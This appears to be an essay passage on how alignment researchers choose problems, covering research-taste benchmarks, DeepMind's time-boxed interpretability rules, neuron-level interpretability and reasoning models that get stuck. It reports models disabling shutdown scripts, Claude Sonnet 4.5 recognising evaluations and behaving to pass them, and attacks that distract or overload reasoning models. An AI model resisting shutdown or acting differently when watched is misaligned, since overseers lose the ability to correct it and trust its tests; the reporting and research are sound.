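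Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most people's views of the problem are probably wrong in some important way. Someone who stubbornly works on the wrong problems may waste more time than Bob did. The critic guessed that this stubbornness had done alignment about as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed to the many leading research programmes of 2018 that hadn't made much progress. The critic thought the safety organisation Redwood Research was right to move away from interpretability, because other plans seemed viable and explaining enough of a model's behaviour seemed too hard.

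Another reviewer, who found much of Wentworth's post insightful, argued that people with well-developed taste in research can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem. This is plausible for researchers whose past choices have turned out well, but it is less reassuring about the beginners in Segerie's counts, most of whom had made few choices by which to judge their taste.

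Suppose solving a neat puzzle is worth 1 and a year's work has a 60 percent chance of solving it, while solving a bottleneck problem is worth 20 and a year's work has a 5 percent chance. On average, a year spent on the puzzle is worth 0.6 and a year spent on the bottleneck is worth 1.0. The bottleneck is the better choice, although 19 out of 20 people who choose it will end the year without a solution.

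Wentworth's selection effect follows from the same numbers. If 100 people start on separate puzzles and 100 on separate bottlenecks, and only those who succeed stay in the field, about 60 of the first group and 5 of the second remain. Puzzles would then occupy 92 percent of the field, even though the bottlenecks were the better bet and nobody had switched to a puzzle.

But the critic can use the numbers too. If solving the puzzle would double somebody's later chance of solving the bottleneck, from 5 to 10 percent, the extra five percentage points would raise the puzzle's value by 1, to 2. Attempting the puzzle would then yield 1.2 on average, which is more than the direct attempt. This depends on somebody taking up the bottleneck afterwards, and Wentworth's selection effect makes that less likely.

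Neither case holds up if the estimate of importance is modestly wrong. If the bottleneck is worth 10 instead of 20, it yields 0.5, and the original puzzle is the better choice at 0.6. Probably no one can estimate the worth of an alignment problem to within a factor of two. The estimated chance of success is hardly more reliable. Even if the bottleneck is worth 20, the puzzle is the better choice when the bottleneck's chance of success is below 3 percent, and few people could tell that from 5 percent. The puzzle's 60 percent is easier to check, because people have tried many similar puzzles.

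### How well anyone judges importance

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how well researchers and AI models can judge safety proposals. The benchmark, published in August, measures whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

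Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. After discussion, they agreed in 49 percent of all 353 comparisons and in 68 percent of those where a researcher reported strong confidence, but there were only 65 of these. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agreed 77 percent of the time on these fairly clear cases.

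The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the 92 pairs when set to reason at the greatest length, and on 48 percent at the lowest setting. Guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, and all the other models scored within that range. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, which the researchers had been told not to do. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans.

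The comparison is less favourable to the humans than the gap between 77 and 60 suggests. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The models had no discussion. A commenter also calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long for a considered opinion.

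More importantly, the benchmark measures agreement among researchers, who can agree and still be wrong. Their overall scores also combined the choice of problem with the quality of the plan, so the study is only indirect evidence of how well they judge a problem's importance. Still, if experienced people usually can't agree on which of two short proposals is better, any one critic's list of bottlenecks is hard to trust. That strengthens Segerie's case for a more varied field, whatever one thinks of interpretability.

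AI models have better prospects on alignment problems that come with a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, also from August 2026, covers problems of this kind. Before such work can start, somebody has to decide which failures matter and how to measure them. In the discussion of *TASTE*, the same author said that tests are easier to build for research with crisp measures, and expected models to get much better at such research as developers train them against those tests. The author was unsure whether good judgement learned there would carry over to problems without such measures.

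Together with the models' low scores at judging proposals, this suggests that AI will make well-specified problems easy to solve before it makes them easy to choose. That is partly a forecast, but if it is right, it changes the invented example. Once an agent can solve the puzzle, a researcher who spends a year on it adds almost nothing, however good the odds of success, because the agent would have solved it anyway. The researcher would contribute more by deciding what the agents should work on, or by turning part of the bottleneck into something they can attempt. The people best at solving puzzles may not be the best at this, and the human scores suggest that most researchers would need to discuss their choices with someone else.

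*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that choosing a direction isn't the main difficulty. Six AI models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and the benchmark compared them with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models could pick up the fields' tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged the AI proposals weakest on expected chance of success. However, the benchmark rewards proposals for resembling what a field did next. If Wentworth is right about alignment, a model could do well on a test like this by proposing the same easy problems as everyone else.

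## Limits on time spent by research teams and AI models since 2025

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Like Segerie, the team now thought researchers should judge interpretability by what it achieves on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains the decision and sets out rules for curiosity-driven research, because "it's easy to get nerd-sniped by interesting but unimportant problems".

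The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately a few of the autoencoders' components could reproduce a network's original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would let anyone do. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that detectors built from interpretable components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Attempts to use the components to make a model forget things also went badly. Nanda and colleagues give no figures for the size of these failures. They still think sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

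Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing its behaviour to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Researchers call such a direction a steering vector, and the one that worked best came from comparing the model's activity on just two contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them. Nanda and colleagues note that the subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, if the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaving, but they doubt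 that it did.

### The team's rules for curiosity

Nanda and colleagues recommend that exploratory research start in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, such as deception in a deployed model or the inner workings of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They exclude toy models and very small language models because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that leading systems don't share.

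The researchers can then follow their curiosity within a time box, a limit set in advance on how long to explore before deciding whether to go on. The team aims for two weeks. Every few days, the researchers should ask themselves what the big idea is and whether they are in a rabbit hole. When the time is up, they review what they have, ideally with someone outside the project. If they have found no way to validate their ideas but still want to continue, they can have one fixed-length extension.

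To validate an idea, researchers need a proxy task, which is a measurable task that shows whether the research is moving towards its real goal. The task can be as simple as predicting how a particular change will affect a model, and they can choose it after they have had the idea. But success at the task has to be enough to convince them they have made progress. If they can't find such a task, they should stop.

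In one such project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom members of the team supervised, compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. They noticed that the two differed mainly at a few points, such as the start of sentences like "Wait, ...", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The ordinary model could also backtrack fairly well if the "Wait" was supplied. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that it was able to backtrack but not reliably at the right moments. To test this, they generated answers with the ordinary model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

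The last rule is to try simple methods first. The team had investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation, which could have justified using elaborate tools on the model's internals. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they stopped there. Nanda and colleagues admit that they share their field's bias towards intellectually satisfying methods, which can nerd-snipe researchers just as problems can.

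### Why failure is a reason to stop

An invented example shows what a time box is for. Suppose a puzzle is equally likely to be easy or hard. A week's work has a 40 percent chance of solving it if it is easy and a 2 percent chance if it is hard. The chance of solving it in the first week is

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, or 21 percent.

Now suppose three weeks have passed without a solution. An easy puzzle had a 0.6³ = 0.216 chance of lasting this long, and a hard one had a 0.98³ = 0.941 chance. The probability that the puzzle is easy has therefore fallen from a half to

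0.216 / (0.216 + 0.941) = 0.187.

The chance of solving it in the fourth week is

0.187 × 0.40 + 0.813 × 0.02 = 0.091, or about 9 percent.

The researcher has now learned that the puzzle is probably one of the hard ones. The researcher may also have become more interested in it, since the work on curiosity suggests that each partial answer can expose a new gap, but that interest doesn't raise the 9 percent. This is a good reason to set the limit beforehand and to bring in an outsider at the end, when the researcher will want to go on.

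When to stop depends on what else the researcher could do. If another project offers a steady 10 percent chance each week of an equally valuable result, the researcher should switch after three weeks. Someone who reviews the work only every two weeks should extend once, because at the first review the puzzle offers a 20 percent chance over the next two weeks, slightly more than the other project's 19 percent. After four weeks, the puzzle's chance over the following two weeks is down to 11 percent. This happens to match the DeepMind team's limit of one extension, but other numbers would give other limits.

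Failure is much less informative when everyone knew from the start that the problem was hard. If the chance of solving it was 2 percent a week, it is still 2 percent after three failed weeks, so any good reason for starting is still a good reason to continue. A two-week limit is therefore better suited to problems of unknown difficulty than to the bottleneck problems that Wentworth wants people to work on. The example also ignores partial progress. A solver who had just found the resistance between diagonal neighbours in Munroe's grid would be wrong to count that week as a failure.

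### Objections to the rules

A commenter on the post doubted that this way of choosing research would ever lead to the most important discoveries. The commenter is almost certainly Richard Ngo, since others in the thread call him Richard and he mentions his own research on "coalitional agency". He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories, or if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years, as the DeepMind team wants its work to do. Ngo had made a similar argument against Segerie.

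Nanda and colleagues accept that the biggest insights may come from undirected exploration, and say their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they think curiosity-driven science already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical. They also relax the two-week limit in reply to such objections, allowing someone who keeps having ideas to continue if they deliberately decide to.

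People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Judging open-ended curiosity as a strategy would also require counting everyone who followed it for years and found nothing. The rules are also looser than the comparison with Newton and Darwin makes them seem, since an exploratory project needs only a promising setting at the start and a test at the end. Newton's mechanics would have passed that test easily. Darwin's work is harder to reconcile with the two-week limit, because he spent about twenty years on natural selection before publishing it.

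Lindsey's approach is better evidence against a strict limit. His team of five start with something they find interesting and try things until they understand it. He finds measured tasks useful as a final check but not much help earlier. The work on test awareness, which Nanda and colleagues use to illustrate the value of proxy tasks, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays, before they had anything to test. Nanda and colleagues agree that looser rules suit this team, which has excellent judgement and early access to new models that few people have studied. They don't expect most of their readers to have these advantages.

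Researchers also risk getting better at the measured task without understanding any more. Ngo thinks something like this happened to AI as a whole when the field stopped trying to understand thinking and pursued results that were easier to measure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it should lie. It would score perfectly on a badly chosen test and miss real deception. But they argue that a task can test understanding directly. In one study they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Even this task was imperfect, because the colleagues had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, and some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents.

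Some important problems have no good proxy task. One example from Nanda and colleagues is detecting deception in future models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. They call this problem extremely important, but think it is hard to study productively until it is clearer what those models will look like. Waiting may be sensible for one team, but if every team waits, the field will end up streetlighting in the way Wentworth described.

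Another commenter had the opposite worry, that researchers already follow their curiosity too freely. Curiosity drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous, so safety researchers who follow it without thinking strategically could also do harm.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. The team still does some basic science, but its main horizon is now far shorter than the ten years Ngo objected to.

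### The findings about single neurons

The DeepMind team thought complete reverse-engineering was out of reach partly because of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, so researchers have to untangle the concepts before they can read the network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent aren't yet understood. In 2023, using weaker tools, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of an older model's neurons, even by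 its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Other researchers have found much the same thing by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled.

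Someone who can explain every neuron in a network still has to explain what the neurons do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

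The findings make complete reverse-engineering look less hopeless than it did in 2025, which weakens one argument for the DeepMind team's decision. But they support its decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders, which researchers adopted largely because they thought neurons were unreadable. The team also said it would judge ambitious methods by their results on practical tasks, and early evidence on those is mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

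Both sides of the argument about curiosity can cite this episode. Cammarata studied neurons for many months, the sort of patient work that Ngo wants to protect. But someone might have caught the original mistake sooner by testing the idea early. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses the combination, and knows of no second published example with the right structure. Under the DeepMind team's rules, the two would have made a prediction at that point, and an obvious one was that some later neuron would use the stored car.

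### Reasoning models that get stuck

AI developers now face a version of the time-box problem with their models. In January 2025, *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, introduced "nerd sniping" as a technical term for cases in which a reasoning model uses far more computation than is typical for a task of that difficulty and seems to get trapped in unproductive loops.

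The OpenAI researchers were studying whether longer reasoning makes models harder to trick, and found that it usually did. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview break a content rule at the lowest of five reasoning settings, and 22.6 at the highest. But some runs used much more computation than others at the same setting. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of runs that used the most computation than in runs near the median.

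This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning made the models easier to trick, because a confusing input could both prolong the reasoning and help the attack. Zaremba and colleagues still warn that an attacker could deliberately draw a model into a problem unrelated to the rules it should be checking. In their experiments, an automated attacker sometimes found such a distraction on its own.

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University and Alibaba gave four reasoning models mathematics problems with flawed logic. They call the result overthinking rather than nerd sniping, and report outputs up to 26.1 times the normal length. That figure is for DeepSeek-R1's longest answer on one set of competition problems, which rose from 467 tokens to 12,206. Its average length on that set rose about 25-fold, but the averages for the other three models rose only about fourfold.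 On a set of simple word problems, the average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by less than a third. Longer answers cost the operator more and can slow the service for other users.

The obvious defence is to limit the number of tokens a model can use before it has to answer. Measurements by Wang and colleagues show that the limit is hard to choose. A limit of 5,000 tokens would have cut off some of Qwen3-Thinking's answers to ordinary competition problems, the longest of which took 9,016 tokens. Yet it would have allowed DeepSeek-R1's average answer to the flawed school-level problems, which took about 4,100 tokens when about 340 was normal. A better rule would compare each run with what that model usually needs for that kind of problem, because a run that has already taken ten times as long as usual is probably stuck.

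Even a well-chosen limit mainly controls how much computation a model uses. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls, and models tend to think too long about simple problems and too little about hard ones. Cutting every answer short would make models think even less about the hard ones. Ideally a model would stop soon after reaching the right answer, but in ordinary use it has no answer key to check against. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies what happens when models continue after reaching the right answer. If the problem itself is flawed, the model should stop and point out the flaw. Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring models for loops and training them on inconsistent problems, but they didn't test either method.

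AI models most resemble nerd-sniped people when they fail to stop. Both can keep working after further effort is no longer worthwhile, and someone else can set a limit for either. The distraction attack is especially like the comic because the model neglects the rules it should be checking, much as the physicist neglects the traffic.

The causes seem to differ. People get absorbed in problems that interest them, but these experiments don't show that a model finds anything interesting. They measured such things as the length of the reasoning, how many of its words signal hesitation or self-correction, and whether attacks succeeded. The models in the Zhejiang and Alibaba study got stuck on broken problems, unlike Munroe's grid, which is a good problem with an elegant answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that models recheck their work repeatedly because training rewarded them for it, which sounds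 more like habit than fascination. Human absorption can also be productive, as it was for Conway, while the OpenAI researchers used the term specifically for reasoning that seemed to be going nowhere.

The shutdown experiments may offer a closer parallel. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt said that shutdown took priority. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these models may tend to seek out anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a script that stands in their way. They couldn't investigate this because OpenAI hasn't released the models for outsiders to examine.
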